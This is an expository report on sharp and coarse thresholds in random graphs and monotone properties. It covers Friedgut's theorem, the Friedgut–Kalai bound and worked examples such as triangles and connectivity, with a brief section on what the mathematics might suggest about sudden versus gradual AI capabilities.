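# Coarse thresholds and local properties: Friedgut's theorem and what it implies for gradual or sudden AI capabilities

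## Random graphs, monotone properties and the width of a threshold

In the mathematics of random structures, a threshold is the density at which a property goes from almost surely absent to almost surely present. Thresholds are usually studied in random graphs. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of the pairs, and it is random when the joined pairs are chosen by chance. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi founded the subject around 1960 and found that a graph changes character at an uneven pace as it gains edges at random.

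Their best-known example concerns the components of a graph, which are its separate connected pieces. If n vertices have on average slightly less than one edge each, the largest component almost surely has at most a constant multiple of log n vertices. (Logarithms here and below are natural; for a million vertices, log n is about 14.) If the average is slightly more than one, the largest component almost surely contains a fixed fraction of all the vertices. Park (2023), in *Threshold phenomena for random discrete structures*, an introduction for non-specialists, calls this a "sudden jump".

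Other properties appear less abruptly. For some, the range of densities over which they appear stays wide relative to the densities themselves, however large the graph grows. Since the 1980s, mathematicians have been working out which properties behave this way and why.

### The random graph G(n,p)

The random graph G(n,p) has n vertices, and each pair of vertices is joined by an edge with probability p, independently of the other pairs. For example, G(10,p) has 45 pairs of vertices, so we can build it by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability p once for each pair and drawing an edge whenever it lands heads.

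The number p is the density of the graph. Ten vertices have 4.5 edges on average at p = 0.1 and 22.5 at p = 0.5. The average number of larger structures, such as triangles, grows faster with density. Ten vertices contain 120 possible triangles, and each is present with probability p³ because it needs three particular edges. The average number of triangles therefore rises from 0.12 at p = 0.1 to 15 at p = 0.5, a 125-fold increase for a fivefold increase in density.

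Every graph is possible at any density p between 0 and 1. At p = 0.5, all of the roughly 35 trillion graphs on ten labelled vertices are equally likely, including the one with no edges. The theory leaves out such atypical graphs and describes what a typical graph looks like as the number of vertices, n, tends to infinity. The densities of interest usually shrink as n grows. A thousand vertices form 499,500 pairs, so a density of one in a thousand already yields about 500 edges.

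A graph property is monotone if adding edges never destroys it. Containing a triangle is monotone, and so is being connected, which means that every vertex can be reached from every other along edges. Having an odd number of edges is not monotone, because adding one edge makes the number even. The definition also applies beyond graphs. In *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures*, Perkins (2024) sets up the subject with N independent coin tosses, where heads means that an ingredient is present. The ingredients may be edges, votes for a candidate in an election, or sites in a porous material through which a fluid can pass.

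Let μ_p(A) be the probability that a random structure of density p has property A. If A is monotone, this probability never decreases as p increases. To see why, suppose each of the 45 pairs has its own fixed random number between 0 and 1, and we draw an edge between a pair once p reaches its number. For every p, the resulting graph is a sample of G(10,p). Raising p only adds edges, so a monotone property stays once it is present.

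If some graphs have property A and others don't, μ_p(A) increases strictly from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. The critical probability, p_c, is the unique density at which μ_p(A) equals one half.

### The threshold window

The critical probability marks where the change happens, and the width of the threshold window measures how quickly. The window is the range of p over which μ_p(A) rises from a small ε to 1 − ε. If ε is 10%, the window runs from the density at which the property has a 10% chance of holding to the density at which it has a 90% chance.

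Two simple properties show how much windows can differ. One is having at least one edge, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^45 on ten vertices. The other is having more than half of all possible edges, which is a majority vote among the pairs of vertices. The table gives their windows for ten and a hundred vertices.

| Property | Vertices | 10% point | p_c | 90% point | Width | Width ÷ p_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
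| At least one edge | 10 | 0.0023 | 0.0153 | 0.0499 | 0.048 | 3.1 |
| At least one edge | 100 | 0.000021 | 0.000140 | 0.000465 | 0.00044 | 3.2 |
| More than half of the edges | 10 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| More than half of the edges | 100 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.018 | 0.036 |

The majority property's window narrows as the graph grows, because the proportion of heads tends to get closer to p as the number of tosses, N, increases. The window's width is of order 1/√N. *Threshold Phenomena and Influences*, by Kalai and Safra, opens with the oldest form of this fact, Condorcet's jury theorem: if each voter independently favours the better candidate with a probability even slightly above one half, a large enough electorate almost surely elects that candidate. The one-edge property's window also narrows as the graph grows, but its critical density falls at about the same rate,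 so the ratio in the last column barely changes.

Bollobás and Thomason proved in *Threshold functions* (1986) that every non-trivial monotone property has a threshold, and that its window is at most of the order of p_c. The ratio therefore cannot grow without limit. The result covers monotone properties of the subsets of any finite set and does not assume symmetry.

They used random sets of a fixed size m instead of a density. Let the critical size m* be the largest size at which the property has probability at most one half, and let ω be any number that is at least 1. The probability is at most 1 − 2^(−1/ω) at sizes up to m*/ω, and at least 1 − 2^(−ω) at sizes of ω(m* + 1) or more. With ω = 10, the probability is at most 6.7% at a tenth of the critical size and at least 99.9% at just over ten times the critical size.

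The original proof relies on a substantial theorem about families of sets. Perkins gives a much shorter one for densities, which works by laying random graphs on top of one another. Take K independent copies of G(n,p) on the same vertices and merge their edges. A given pair has an edge in the merged graph with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is at most Kp. If even one copy has the property, the merged graph has it too, because merging only adds edges. So the merged graph can lack the property only when all K copies lack it, and that gives

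μ_{Kp}(A) ≥ 1 − (1 − μ_p(A))^K.

At the critical density p_c, a single copy lacks the property half the time, and four copies all lack it one time in sixteen. The property therefore has a probability of at least 15/16, about 94%, at 4p_c. A similar argument gives a lower bound for the 10% point. If the property had a 10% chance at p_c/7, seven merged copies would have it with a probability of at least 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%. This is impossible, because their density is no higher than p_c, where the probability is only 50%. The 10% point must therefore lie above p_c/7 and the 90% point below 4p_c, so the window is narrower than 4p_c for any monotone property. For the property of having at least one edge, the window is about 3.2p_c wide, which is close to that limit.

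### Sharp and coarse thresholds

The theorem of Bollobás and Thomason gives an upper bound on the ratio of the window to p_c but no lower bound. Friedgut's *Sharp thresholds of graph properties, and the k-sat problem* (1999) classifies thresholds by how this ratio behaves as the structure grows. If the ratio tends to zero, the threshold is sharp, so a large enough structure almost surely lacks the property at a density 1% below p_c and almost surely has it at a density 1% above. If the ratio stays above some fixed positive number, the threshold is coarse. In the table, having more than half of the edges has a sharp threshold, and having at least one edge has a coarse one.

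Erdős and Rényi used "threshold" in a weaker sense. For them it is any density such that a graph almost surely lacks the property when its density is smaller by a factor that grows without limit, and almost surely has it when its density is larger by such a factor. Every monotone property has a threshold in this sense, whether or not the threshold is sharp. Perkins uses "coarse" for every threshold that is not sharp, as do Kalai and Safra. This differs from Friedgut's usage only in unusual cases. One example is the property defined as "is connected" for graphs with an even number of vertices and "contains a triangle" for graphs with an odd number. Its ratio falls towards zero along the even sizes but stays above a positive constant along the odd ones, so its threshold is coarse by their definition and neither sharp nor coarse by Friedgut's.

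Sharpness is also a property of a sequence of ever larger structures. The threshold window for a random graph on a hundred vertices has a definite width, which can be called large or small but not, strictly speaking, sharp or coarse.

### Absolute and relative width

The table is easy to misread because absolute and relative width rank the two properties in opposite orders. Absolute width is measured in p itself, and relative width is that number divided by p_c. On a hundred vertices, the window for having at least one edge has an absolute width of 0.00044, about forty times narrower than the 0.018 window for having more than half of the possible edges. But the threshold for having at least one edge is the coarse one, because coarseness depends on relative width.

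As long as p_c stays away from 0 and 1, the choice hardly matters. Dividing by a number near one half only doubles every width, and a window that shrinks by one measure shrinks by the other. The measures part company when p_c tends to zero. A window that starts near zero and ends near zero has to be narrow in absolute terms, whatever the property is like. Someone who raises the density by fixed steps of 0.01 would then see the property arrive all at once. Someone who raises it by 1% at a time might need several hundred steps to get across. (For densities that tend to 1 the same problem arises in mirror image, and Kalai and Safra accordingly divide by the smaller of p_c and 1 − p_c.)

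The title of Friedgut and Kalai's 1996 paper, *Every monotone graph property has a sharp threshold*, refers to absolute width. They showed that for every monotone graph property, the window in p is at most a constant times 1/log n, which tends to zero. The title is therefore consistent with a standard example of a coarse threshold, the one for containing a triangle, which is a monotone graph property.

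But that bound carries little information for a property whose p_c tends to zero quickly. With a thousand vertices, 1/log n is about 0.145, roughly ninety times the critical density for containing a triangle. The mathematician Rossignol warns that a bound of this kind "may be very rough" when the threshold's location goes to 0 or 1.

Friedgut worked on both questions as a doctoral student. In *KKL's influence on me* (Friedgut, 2022), a survey of his own work, he recalls that Gil Kalai and Nati Linial gave him the absolute question as his first problem. The relative question followed because many interesting graph properties have critical densities that tend to zero. He illustrates the relative question with two properties that this report will use as running examples.

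- Containing a triangle has a critical density of about 1.6/n, or 0.0016 for a thousand vertices.
- Being connected has a critical density of about (log n)/n, or 0.007 for a thousand vertices.

Both densities tend to zero, and both windows have a width of order 1/n. For the triangle, p_c is also of order 1/n, so the threshold is coarse. For connectivity, p_c is larger by a factor of about log n, so the ratio of the width to p_c tends to zero and the threshold is sharp. This ratio falls slowly, since log n only doubles between a thousand vertices and a million.

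### Why the subject enters debates about AI

Threshold theorems suggest one way that smoothly growing inputs could produce a sudden capability. Suppose a capability needs many ingredients in combination, and training supplies more of them as data and computing power grow. If the capability behaves like a monotone property with a sharp threshold, it will almost surely be absent through most of that growth and then appear within a small percentage rise. It is an open question whether trained systems resemble random structures closely enough for this to apply. In the mathematics, coarse thresholds are the exception, and Kalai and Safra advise expecting a sharp one unless there is a good reason not to. For graph properties, Friedgut identified that reason as the existence of some small structure that nearly determines by itself whether a graph has the property.

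## Why symmetry makes the window narrow: the Friedgut–Kalai theorem

The bound of order 1/log n on the window of a graph property is a special case of a theorem about N yes/no ingredients of any kind. Friedgut and Kalai assumed that the property is monotone and that no ingredient plays a special part in it. They expressed the second assumption through relabellings: a property is symmetric if, for any two ingredients, some relabelling carries one to the other and leaves the property unchanged. (In algebraic terms, the property is invariant under a transitive group of permutations.)

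Every graph property is symmetric in this sense, because it does not depend on the names of the vertices, and renaming the vertices can carry any pair to any other pair. The definition does not require the property to survive every rearrangement of the pairs, some of which would scatter the three edges of a triangle across the graph.

The theorem involves a constant c₁ that is the same for every property and every N. If a symmetric monotone property A has μ_p(A) > ε, then μ_q(A) > 1 − ε at the density

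q = p + c₁ · log(1/(2ε)) / log N.

The window is therefore at most a constant times log(1/ε)/log N. It shrinks to zero as N grows, but slowly, since N has to be squared to halve the bound. The choice of ε matters less, since going from a 10–90% window to a 1–99% window multiplies the bound by 2.4. For a graph on n vertices, N is about n²/2, so log N is about 2 log n, which gives the 1/log n bound.

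### The proof

Suppose we draw every ingredient but one at random. The influence of the remaining ingredient is the probability that the property holds with that ingredient and fails without it. In an election, this is the chance that a given voter decides the result. The total influence I is the sum of all N influences.

For a property that has probability one half at p = 1/2, an elementary inequality shows that the influences add up to at least 1, so the largest of them is at least 1/N. In 1988 Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nati Linial gained a factor of log N. They proved that some ingredient has an influence of at least

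c · μ(1 − μ) · log N / N,

where μ is the probability of the property and c is a constant.

They used Fourier analysis, which here means writing the property as a sum of terms, one for each set S of ingredients. The term for S depends only on whether an even or odd number of the ingredients in S are present. Its squared coefficient is the weight of S, and the total influence is, up to a constant factor, the sum of each set's weight times its size. If the total influence is a modest number K, most of the weight must lie on sets whose size is at most of order K. An inequality of Bonami, Beckner and Gross limits how much of that weight a rarely decisive ingredient can account for. An ingredient of influence δ contributes at most about 3^d · δ^(3/2) to the weight on sets of up to d ingredients, which is far less than δ when δ is tiny. If every influence were tiny, these contributions would add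 up to less than the weight that must lie on the small sets.

It follows that some ingredient has influence at least e^(−CK), for some constant C. *Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?* (Kelman, Kindler and colleagues, 2019) quotes the theorem in this form. The factor log N comes from considering two cases. If K is at least log N/(2C), the average influence is at least of order log N/N. If K is smaller, some ingredient has influence above N^(−1/2), which is larger than log N/N.

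The 1988 theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial covers p = 1/2. They extended it to other densities in 1992 with Bourgain and Katznelson, and Friedgut and Kalai started from this extension. If a property is symmetric, some relabelling that preserves it carries any given ingredient to any other, so all N ingredients have the same influence. Since one of them has influence of order log N/N, they all do, and the total influence is at least c · μ(1 − μ) · log N.

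Raising the density of one ingredient by a small amount δ adds that ingredient to a fraction δ of all outcomes. This produces the property only where the ingredient is decisive, so μ rises by δ times the ingredient's influence. When all N densities rise together, these gains add up, so the slope dμ_p(A)/dp equals the total influence I, an identity due to Margulis and Russo.

In *Threshold Phenomena*, Linial and Ré (2005) use the logarithm of μ to show that the steep slope makes the window narrow. As long as μ is below one half, 1 − μ is at least one half, so log μ rises at a rate of at least (c/2) · log N. For μ to go from ε to one half, log μ has to rise by log(1/(2ε)), which takes an increase in density of at most (2/c) · log(1/(2ε))/log N. The same argument, applied to the probability that the property fails, covers the upper half of the window. Adding the two halves gives the theorem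 with c₁ = 4/c. Friedgut calls the proof "embarrassingly simple", which is fair given the theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial.

Friedgut and Kalai did not compute the constant in their bound. Rossignol (2005), in *Threshold for monotone symmetric properties through a logarithmic Sobolev inequality*, followed their steps and found that the window is at most 7.03 · log((1 − ε)/ε)/log N. He then replaced the Bonami–Beckner–Gross inequality with a sharper one, which brings the factor 7.03 arbitrarily close to 1 for large N. In the limit, the 10–90% window is at most about 2.2/log N. However, the correction terms in his formula shrink slowly. For 10,001 ingredients, the limiting expression is 0.24, but the full formula gives an upper bound of only 0.68. For a graph on a thousand vertices, which has 499,500 possible edges, the full bound is 0.45. At these sizes the theorem rules out very little,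 and actual windows are usually much narrower.

### A dictator, a majority and the tribes

Without symmetry, the window may not narrow at all as N grows. Suppose a single ingredient, called a dictator in voting theory, decides whether the property holds. The probability of the property is then μ_p = p, and the 10–90% window runs from 0.1 to 0.9, a width of 0.8 for every N. The theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial still holds because that ingredient has influence 1, but the others have influence 0, so the total influence is 1 for every N.

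A majority vote is at the other extreme, because no rearrangement of the voters changes the result. With 10,001 voters at p = 1/2, each voter has about a 0.8% chance of being decisive. The total influence is therefore about 80, and the 10–90% window is only about 0.013 wide, much narrower than the theorem requires.

To get a window as wide as the theorem allows, we need a property that treats all ingredients alike but still depends on small groups. Ben-Or and Linial devised one, known as tribes. We divide the ingredients into equal groups, called tribes, and the property holds if all the members of at least one tribe are present. It is symmetric because swapping members within a tribe, or swapping whole tribes, doesn't change whether it holds.

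With 710 tribes of ten members each, N is 7,100 and the critical probability p_c is almost exactly one half. The 10% point is 0.414 and the 90% point is 0.564. Between them, the average number of complete tribes rises from about 0.1 to 2.3, a factor of 22. A 36% increase in p is enough for this because a tribe is complete with probability p^10. Larger tribes would make the change faster, but if p_c is to stay at one half, their size can't exceed roughly log₂ N, because otherwise no tribe would be likely to be complete. The logarithm comes from this limit on tribe size. Doubling the size to twenty halves the window but requires about two thousand times as many ingredients.

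| Property | 10–90% window, N = 7,100 | 10–90% window, N = 14.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| One ingredient decides | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tribes | 0.15 | 0.076 |
| Majority | 0.015 | 0.00034 |

For very large N, the tribes window is about 1.07/log N, roughly half of Rossignol's upper bound. So no general bound for symmetric properties can have a smaller order than 1/log N, and for thresholds at p = 1/2 only the constant is unsettled. *Optimal Thresholds for Monotone Non-Boolean Functions* (2025) extends the bound to ingredients and outcomes that can take more than two values, as in an election with several candidates, and shows that it is tight there too.

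The window can be narrow even without exact symmetry. *Threshold Intervals under Group Symmetries* (Bourgain and Kalai, 1998) starts from an inequality that Michel Talagrand proved in 1994. At densities away from 0 and 1, the inequality shows that the slope is at least a constant times log(1/γ) · μ(1 − μ), where γ is the largest single influence. If γ is small throughout the window, the window must be narrow, even if some ingredients matter several times as much as others. Symmetry is a convenient way to ensure that no influence is large.

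### Narrower windows for graph properties

Tribes is not a graph property, and graphs have more symmetry than the theorem uses. Friedgut and Kalai suspected that for graph properties the widest possible window is of order 1/log² n instead of 1/log n. Bourgain and Kalai came close to proving this. For every τ > 0, they showed that the window is at most (log n)^(−2+τ) times a constant that depends on τ.

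They measured symmetry by counting how many places a small set of ingredients can be moved to. In the tribes example, a complete tribe of ten can be moved to only 710 places, because a relabelling that preserves the property must move each tribe onto a tribe. A graph on 120 vertices has nearly the same number of ingredients, 7,140 possible edges, but any set of ten edges can be moved to at least 190 million places. The number is smallest when the ten edges join all pairs among five vertices.

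Kelman and colleagues later found a simpler argument and a sharper bound. They showed that if a property has total influence K and its probability stays away from 0 and 1, then some set S of at most order K ingredients has a Fourier coefficient of at least about K^(−C|S|), where |S| is the size of S. By symmetry, every set that S can be relabelled into has the same coefficient. The squares of all coefficients add up to at most 1, so there can be at most about K^(2C|S|) such sets.

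In a graph, t edges touch at least about √t vertices, so the logarithm of the number of images is at least of order √t · log n. This is compatible with the upper limit only if t is at least of order (log n/log K)². Since t is also at most of order K, the total influence must be at least of order log² n/(log log n)². Kelman and colleagues state this for p = 1/2 and note that many of their results have analogues at other densities. A slope of this size throughout the window would make its width at most of order (log log n)²/log² n. (Friedgut's survey quotes the result with log log n to the first power, but the derivation in the paper has it squared.)

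Large cliques show that the bound on the window's width can't be improved much further. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. In a random graph on a thousand vertices, the average number of cliques with 16 vertices is 0.03 at p = 0.50, 0.34 at p = 0.51 and 3.5 at p = 0.52. It rises this quickly because each clique contains 120 edges, which makes the average proportional to p^120. In general, the largest clique in G(n,1/2) has about 2 log₂ n vertices, and therefore on the order of log² n edges. Changing the average number of cliques of that size by a fixed factor takes a change in p of order 1/log² n, so the window for containing one has a width of that order.

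Bourgain and Kalai also analysed other kinds of symmetry. If the ingredients are triples of points instead of pairs, and relabelling the points preserves the property, the widest window is close to 1/(log N)^(3/2). They paid particular attention to primitive groups, whose relabellings do not preserve any division of the ingredients into blocks such as tribes. If a primitive group contains all rearrangements of the ingredients, or all those made up of an even number of swaps, the widest window is of order 1/√N. For every other primitive group, some property has a window at least of order 1/log² N, so no primitive group has a widest window between these two orders.

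Friedgut and Kalai's 1996 paper also contains a conjecture that would sharpen such results. If the Fourier weights are treated as a probability distribution over sets of ingredients, the conjecture is that the distribution's entropy, a measure of how widely it is spread, is at most a constant times the total influence. Under symmetry, a set and all its images carry equal weight, which spreads the distribution, so a proof would turn symmetry into a lower bound on the slope. Paraashar and Saurabh (2026) write in *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations* that the conjecture would imply the theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial and strengthen the known estimates for sharp thresholds. It remains open. In *Further evidence towards the Fourier Entropy-Influence conjecture*, González, MacManus and Pereyra (2026) prove it for some new classes of functions and note that nobody has proved it for all monotone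 functions.

### Where the bound stops being useful

All of these bounds concern absolute width. To prove sharpness when p_c tends to zero, the theorem needs a version that takes small densities into account. Talagrand and, independently, Friedgut and Kalai found one. At small p, the slope is at least of order

μ(1 − μ) · log N / (p · log(1/p)).

For fixed ε, the theorem of Bollobás and Thomason keeps every density in the window within a constant factor of p_c. Integrating the slope as before therefore gives a window of at most a constant times p_c · log(1/p_c)/log N. Dividing by p_c leaves a bound on the relative width:

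width / p_c ≤ C · log(1/p_c) / log N,

where C depends only on ε.

If p_c = N^(−a), then log(1/p_c) = a · log N, and the right-hand side is C · a. The bound proves a threshold sharp exactly when a tends to zero, written p_c = N^(−o(1)). The critical density p_c may then tend to zero, but more slowly than any fixed negative power of N. For example, the bound proves sharpness when p_c is 1/log N but not when it is N^(−0.01).

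Cliques illustrate both cases. The critical density for containing a clique of k vertices is about n^(−2/(k−1)), or N^(−1/(k−1)), so a is about 1/(k − 1). If k increases with n, however slowly, a tends to zero and the theorem implies that the threshold is sharp. If k is fixed, so is a, and the theorem only bounds the relative width by a constant, which the theorem of Bollobás and Thomason already does.

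For the property of containing a triangle, k is 3 and a is one half. The critical density for connectivity is larger only by a factor of order log n, so a also tends to one half there. The bound on the relative width is therefore nearly the same for both properties, although only connectivity has a sharp threshold. Even a better bound could not settle such cases if it depended only on N and p_c, because it would also have to hold for the triangle property, whose threshold is coarse.

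Stronger symmetry does not guarantee a sharp threshold either. Having at least one ingredient present is as symmetric a property as a majority vote, since every rearrangement of the ingredients preserves it, but its threshold is coarse. Rossignol used this property to show that the factor p · log(1/p) in the slope bound cannot be improved at small densities. Bourgain and Kalai's better bounds do not cover these cases, because their theorem requires p to be at least on the order of some fixed power of 1/log N.

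*Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation* (2026) therefore places the 1996 theorem on the "additive p-scale", which measures absolute width. To distinguish connectivity from containing a triangle by relative width, Friedgut had to examine which sets of edges give a graph the property, and in particular whether a few edges are enough.

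## How small structures produce a coarse threshold

Three edges are enough to form a triangle in a graph of any size, while connecting n vertices takes at least n − 1 edges. We can calculate the whole curve of how the probability rises for each property, and the two curves show how the number of edges required affects the width of the window.

### The triangle

A graph on n vertices has about n³/6 sets of three vertices, and each forms a triangle with probability p³. At density p = c/n, the average number of triangles, λ, is therefore about c³/6, whatever the size of the graph.

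If triangles appeared independently, the probability of having none would be (1 − p³)^(n³/6), which tends to exp(−λ) as n grows. They are not quite independent, because two triangles can share an edge. In his MIT lecture notes, *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*, Zhao controls this dependence by counting such pairs. Each pair has four vertices and five edges, so the average number of pairs is about n⁴p⁵/4, or c⁵/(4n). For a thousand vertices at the critical density, that is about 0.003.

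Because overlaps are so rare, the number of triangles tends to a Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare events occur when there are many nearly independent chances for them. This can be proved by comparing the average numbers of ordered pairs, triples and larger groups of distinct triangles with the corresponding averages for a Poisson distribution, which are λ², λ³ and so on when the mean is λ. In the random graph, pairs of triangles with no common edge contribute almost exactly λ², and the contribution of overlapping pairs vanishes as n grows. The same argument works for triples and larger groups, and together these averages determine the distribution.

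The probability of at least one triangle therefore tends to 1 − exp(−c³/6). Solving for c puts the 10% point at 0.86/n, the critical density at 1.61/n and the 90% point at 2.40/n. These values and the other figures below are direct calculations from the limiting formulas. The density has to grow by a factor of 2.8 to cross the window, whether the graph has a thousand vertices or a billion.

### Other small structures

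The factor of 2.8 comes from the three edges of the triangle. The probability of at least one triangle is 10% when λ = 0.105 and 90% when λ = 2.30, so λ has to grow by a factor of 21.85. Since λ is proportional to p³, the density has to grow by the cube root of 21.85. For a structure with e edges, the average number of copies is proportional to p^e, and the factor becomes

21.85^(1/e),

as long as the number of copies also follows a Poisson distribution.

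Béla Bollobás proved in 1981 that it does if the structure is strictly balanced, meaning it has more edges per vertex than any smaller structure contained in it. Trees, cycles and complete graphs qualify. So does every connected graph whose vertices all have the same number of edges. *Universality in prelimiting tail behavior for regular subgraph counts* (2023) explains that any smaller part of such a graph must include a vertex that has lost an edge, which lowers the average number of edges per vertex.

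*Monadic second-order properties of very sparse random graphs* (2016) gives the general formula. For a strictly balanced structure with v vertices and e edges, at density p = c · n^(−v/e), the number of copies tends to a Poisson distribution with mean c^e/a. Here a is the number of ways to rearrange the structure's vertices without changing its edges, which is 6 for a triangle and 24 for a complete graph on four vertices. Both v and a affect where the window lies, but they cancel out of the ratio between its ends.

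| Structure | Edges | 90% point ÷ 10% point | Width ÷ p_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single edge | 1 | 21.85 | 3.17 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2.80 | 0.96 |
| Complete graph on 4 vertices | 6 | 1.67 | 0.49 |
| Complete graph on 6 vertices | 15 | 1.23 | 0.20 |
| Complete graph on 10 vertices | 45 | 1.07 | 0.07 |

All five thresholds are coarse, because none of these ratios changes as n grows. But the windows narrow as the structures get larger, and for a structure with 45 edges, a 7% rise in density is enough to cross the window.

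Strict balance keeps copies from appearing in clumps. Up to a constant, the average number of pairs of copies that share a given part is λ² divided by the average number of copies of that part. If the part has fewer edges per vertex than the whole structure, it is very common at the density where the whole structure first appears, so pairs of copies that share it are rare.

The average number of copies of a structure can be misleading when part of the structure is denser than the whole. Zhao's example is a complete graph on four vertices with one extra edge leading to a fifth vertex. It has 7 edges and 5 vertices, or 1.4 edges per vertex, while the complete graph inside it has 1.5. With a million vertices and p = 0.00007, the average number of copies is about 1.4, but at least 99.5% of graphs contain none, because the average number of complete graphs on four vertices is only 0.005. The rare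 graph that does have such a complete graph contains roughly 280 copies at once, because each of the four vertices has about 70 other edges. The threshold is therefore the one for the complete graph, and the window spans a factor of 1.67 instead of the 1.55 that seven edges would give.

A structure can also be balanced without being strictly balanced. Two separate triangles, for example, have one edge per vertex, the same as each triangle alone. This structure also has a coarse threshold. A graph contains it when the graph has at least two triangles, and the Poisson distribution then gives a factor of 1.94, larger than the 1.67 for a strictly balanced structure with six edges.

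### Why the size has to be bounded

A witness is a set of edges whose presence guarantees that a graph has a property. For the property of containing a triangle, the only witnesses we need to consider are triangles. A property is local if every graph that has it contains a witness with at most K edges, where K is a fixed number.

Every local property has a coarse threshold, even when its witnesses are not balanced. Fleischmann (2024), in *Sharp Thresholds for Ramsey Properties*, gives a short proof. Draw a random graph of density p, and then keep each of its edges with probability r. The result is a random graph of density rp. If the first graph had the property, it contained a witness with at most K edges, and all of them survive with probability at least r^K. Hence

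μ_{rp}(A) ≥ r^K · μ_p(A).

If p is the 90% point and r^K = 1/9, the probability at density rp is still at least 10%. The 90% point is therefore at least 9^(1/K) times the 10% point, which is a factor of 2.08 for K = 3 and 1.02 for K = 100.

This lower limit does not depend on n, so the window can't become narrow relative to p_c as the graph grows. If K increases with n, the limit tends to 1 and the argument no longer rules out a sharp threshold. For instance, the property of containing a clique whose size grows with n has a sharp threshold.

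Some properties with witnesses of every size still have coarse thresholds. One example is containing a cycle, since a cycle (a closed loop of edges) can have any length from three to n. *The property of having a k-regular subgraph has a sharp threshold* (2013) calls this threshold "semi sharp". At p = c/n, the probability of a cycle stays away from 0 and 1 for every c below 1, and tends to 1 for every c above 1.

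At density c/n, the average number of cycles with k edges is about c^k/(2k), and the numbers of cycles of different lengths are approximately independent Poisson variables. *Multivariate Poisson approximation of joint subgraph counts in random graphs* (2025) develops a joint approximation for strictly balanced structures with equal densities, which includes this case. Adding the averages over all lengths gives a 10% point of 0.67/n, a critical density of 0.94/n and a 90% point just below 1/n. Cycles of any length count, but long ones rarely determine whether a graph contains a cycle. At the critical density, only about 3% of graphs contain a cycle but none with 20 edges or fewer.

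### Connectivity

The smallest witnesses for connectivity are spanning trees, which join all the vertices with n − 1 edges. A count like the one for triangles doesn't help here, because there are far too many possible trees and they overlap too much. Counting the vertices that prevent the graph from being connected is easier.

A vertex with no edges, called an isolated vertex, disconnects the graph. Each of its n − 1 possible edges has to be absent, so the average number of isolated vertices is n(1 − p)^(n−1), or about n · exp(−np). At a density of p = (log n + x)/n, this comes to exp(−x). Perkins explains that the number of isolated vertices is again approximately Poisson, so the probability of having none tends to

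exp(−exp(−x)).

Erdős and Rényi showed that near this density a graph without isolated vertices is almost surely connected, because a larger group of vertices is very unlikely to be cut off from the rest. The formula therefore also gives the probability that the graph is connected.

The 10% point is at x = −0.83 and the 90% point is at x = 2.25, so the window is 3.08/n wide. For a million vertices, the density rises across it from 12.98/n to 16.07/n, a factor of 1.24.

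To cross the window, the average number of triangles has to rise by a factor of 21.85, and the average number of isolated vertices has to fall by the same factor. These averages respond differently to density. Increasing the density p by 1% raises the average number of triangles by 3% for any n. Near the threshold for connectivity, the same increase lowers the average number of isolated vertices by about 13% for a million vertices and by about 24% for a trillion.

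The word "local" has two senses here, which can be confusing. Perkins calls an isolated vertex a "local obstruction", and it is local in the sense that it concerns one vertex. In the theory of coarse thresholds, a property is local only if the number of ingredients involved is bounded. Having an isolated vertex is not local in this second sense, because all n − 1 pairs that include the vertex must lack an edge, and that number grows with the graph. Zhao uses the second sense when he calls containing a given subgraph "local" and connectivity "global".

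Because connectivity has a sharp threshold, its factor tends to 1, but very slowly. The factor falls to 1.1 at about 57 trillion vertices and to 1.01 at more than 10^134. At a million vertices, the window for connectivity is slightly wider than the window for containing a complete graph on six vertices, whose factor is 1.23, even though the second threshold is coarse. The widths at that size are therefore not enough to tell which threshold is sharp.

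### Decisive edges and the log-slope

A second way to compare the two properties is by the log-slope of their probability curves, p · dμ_p(A)/dp. This is the rate at which the probability rises when the density p grows by a given percentage. If the log-slope is 1, increasing p by 1% adds about one percentage point to the probability.

The slope dμ_p(A)/dp is the total influence, which is the expected number of decisive pairs, meaning pairs whose edge determines whether the graph has the property. The log-slope is p times this number. Whether a pair is decisive depends only on the other pairs, so a decisive pair has an edge with probability p. The log-slope is therefore the average number of edges whose removal would destroy the property.

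For triangles this number is easy to find. If the graph contains exactly one triangle, removing any of its three edges destroys the property. If it contains two triangles, they almost surely share no edge, and no single removal destroys both. A Poisson variable with mean λ equals one with probability λ · exp(−λ), so the log-slope is

3λ · exp(−λ).

The slope of the probability against the logarithm of the density is largest at λ = 1, where it is about 1.10, so a 1% rise in density adds at most about 1.1 percentage points to the probability.

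The same reasoning applies to every local property. An edge whose removal would destroy the property must belong to every witness in the graph, so there are at most K such edges. The log-slope is therefore at most K for any n.

For connectivity, the decisive edges are those whose removal would disconnect the graph. Near the threshold, almost all of them are the only edge of some vertex. At p = (log n)/n, the graph has about log n vertices with a single edge, and it is connected with probability about exp(−1), or 0.37. Multiplying the two gives a log-slope of about 0.37 · log n, which grows without limit as n increases.

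| Vertices | Triangle: 90% ÷ 10% point | Connectivity: 90% ÷ 10% point | Triangle: largest log-slope | Connectivity: log-slope at (log n)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 2.80 | 1.51 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| One million | 2.80 | 1.24 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| One trillion | 2.80 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 10.2 |

### Gradual across many graphs, sudden in each

Suppose we start with n vertices and no edges, and add randomly chosen edges one at a time. Every monotone property appears at a single step of this process, whether its threshold is coarse or sharp. For example, at some step a new edge completes the first triangle, and the graph contains a triangle from then on. A coarse threshold therefore doesn't mean that the property develops gradually.

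The threshold describes how much the timing of that step varies from one graph to another. *Threshold functions for small subgraphs in simple graphs and multigraphs* (2018) gives a version of Bollobás's Poisson law that fixes the number of edges instead of the density. A graph with cn edges has (2c)³/6 triangles on average, which agrees with the earlier formula because a density of 2c/n produces about cn edges.

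In a random graph on a million vertices, the first triangle appears after about 811,000 edges on average, with a standard deviation of about 295,000, or 36% of the mean. In the middle 80% of graphs, it appears between 430,000 and 1.2 million edges. The graph becomes connected after about 7.2 million edges on average, with a standard deviation of about 640,000, or 9% of the mean. On a trillion vertices, the standard deviation falls to 4.5% of the mean for connectivity but is still 36% for the first triangle.

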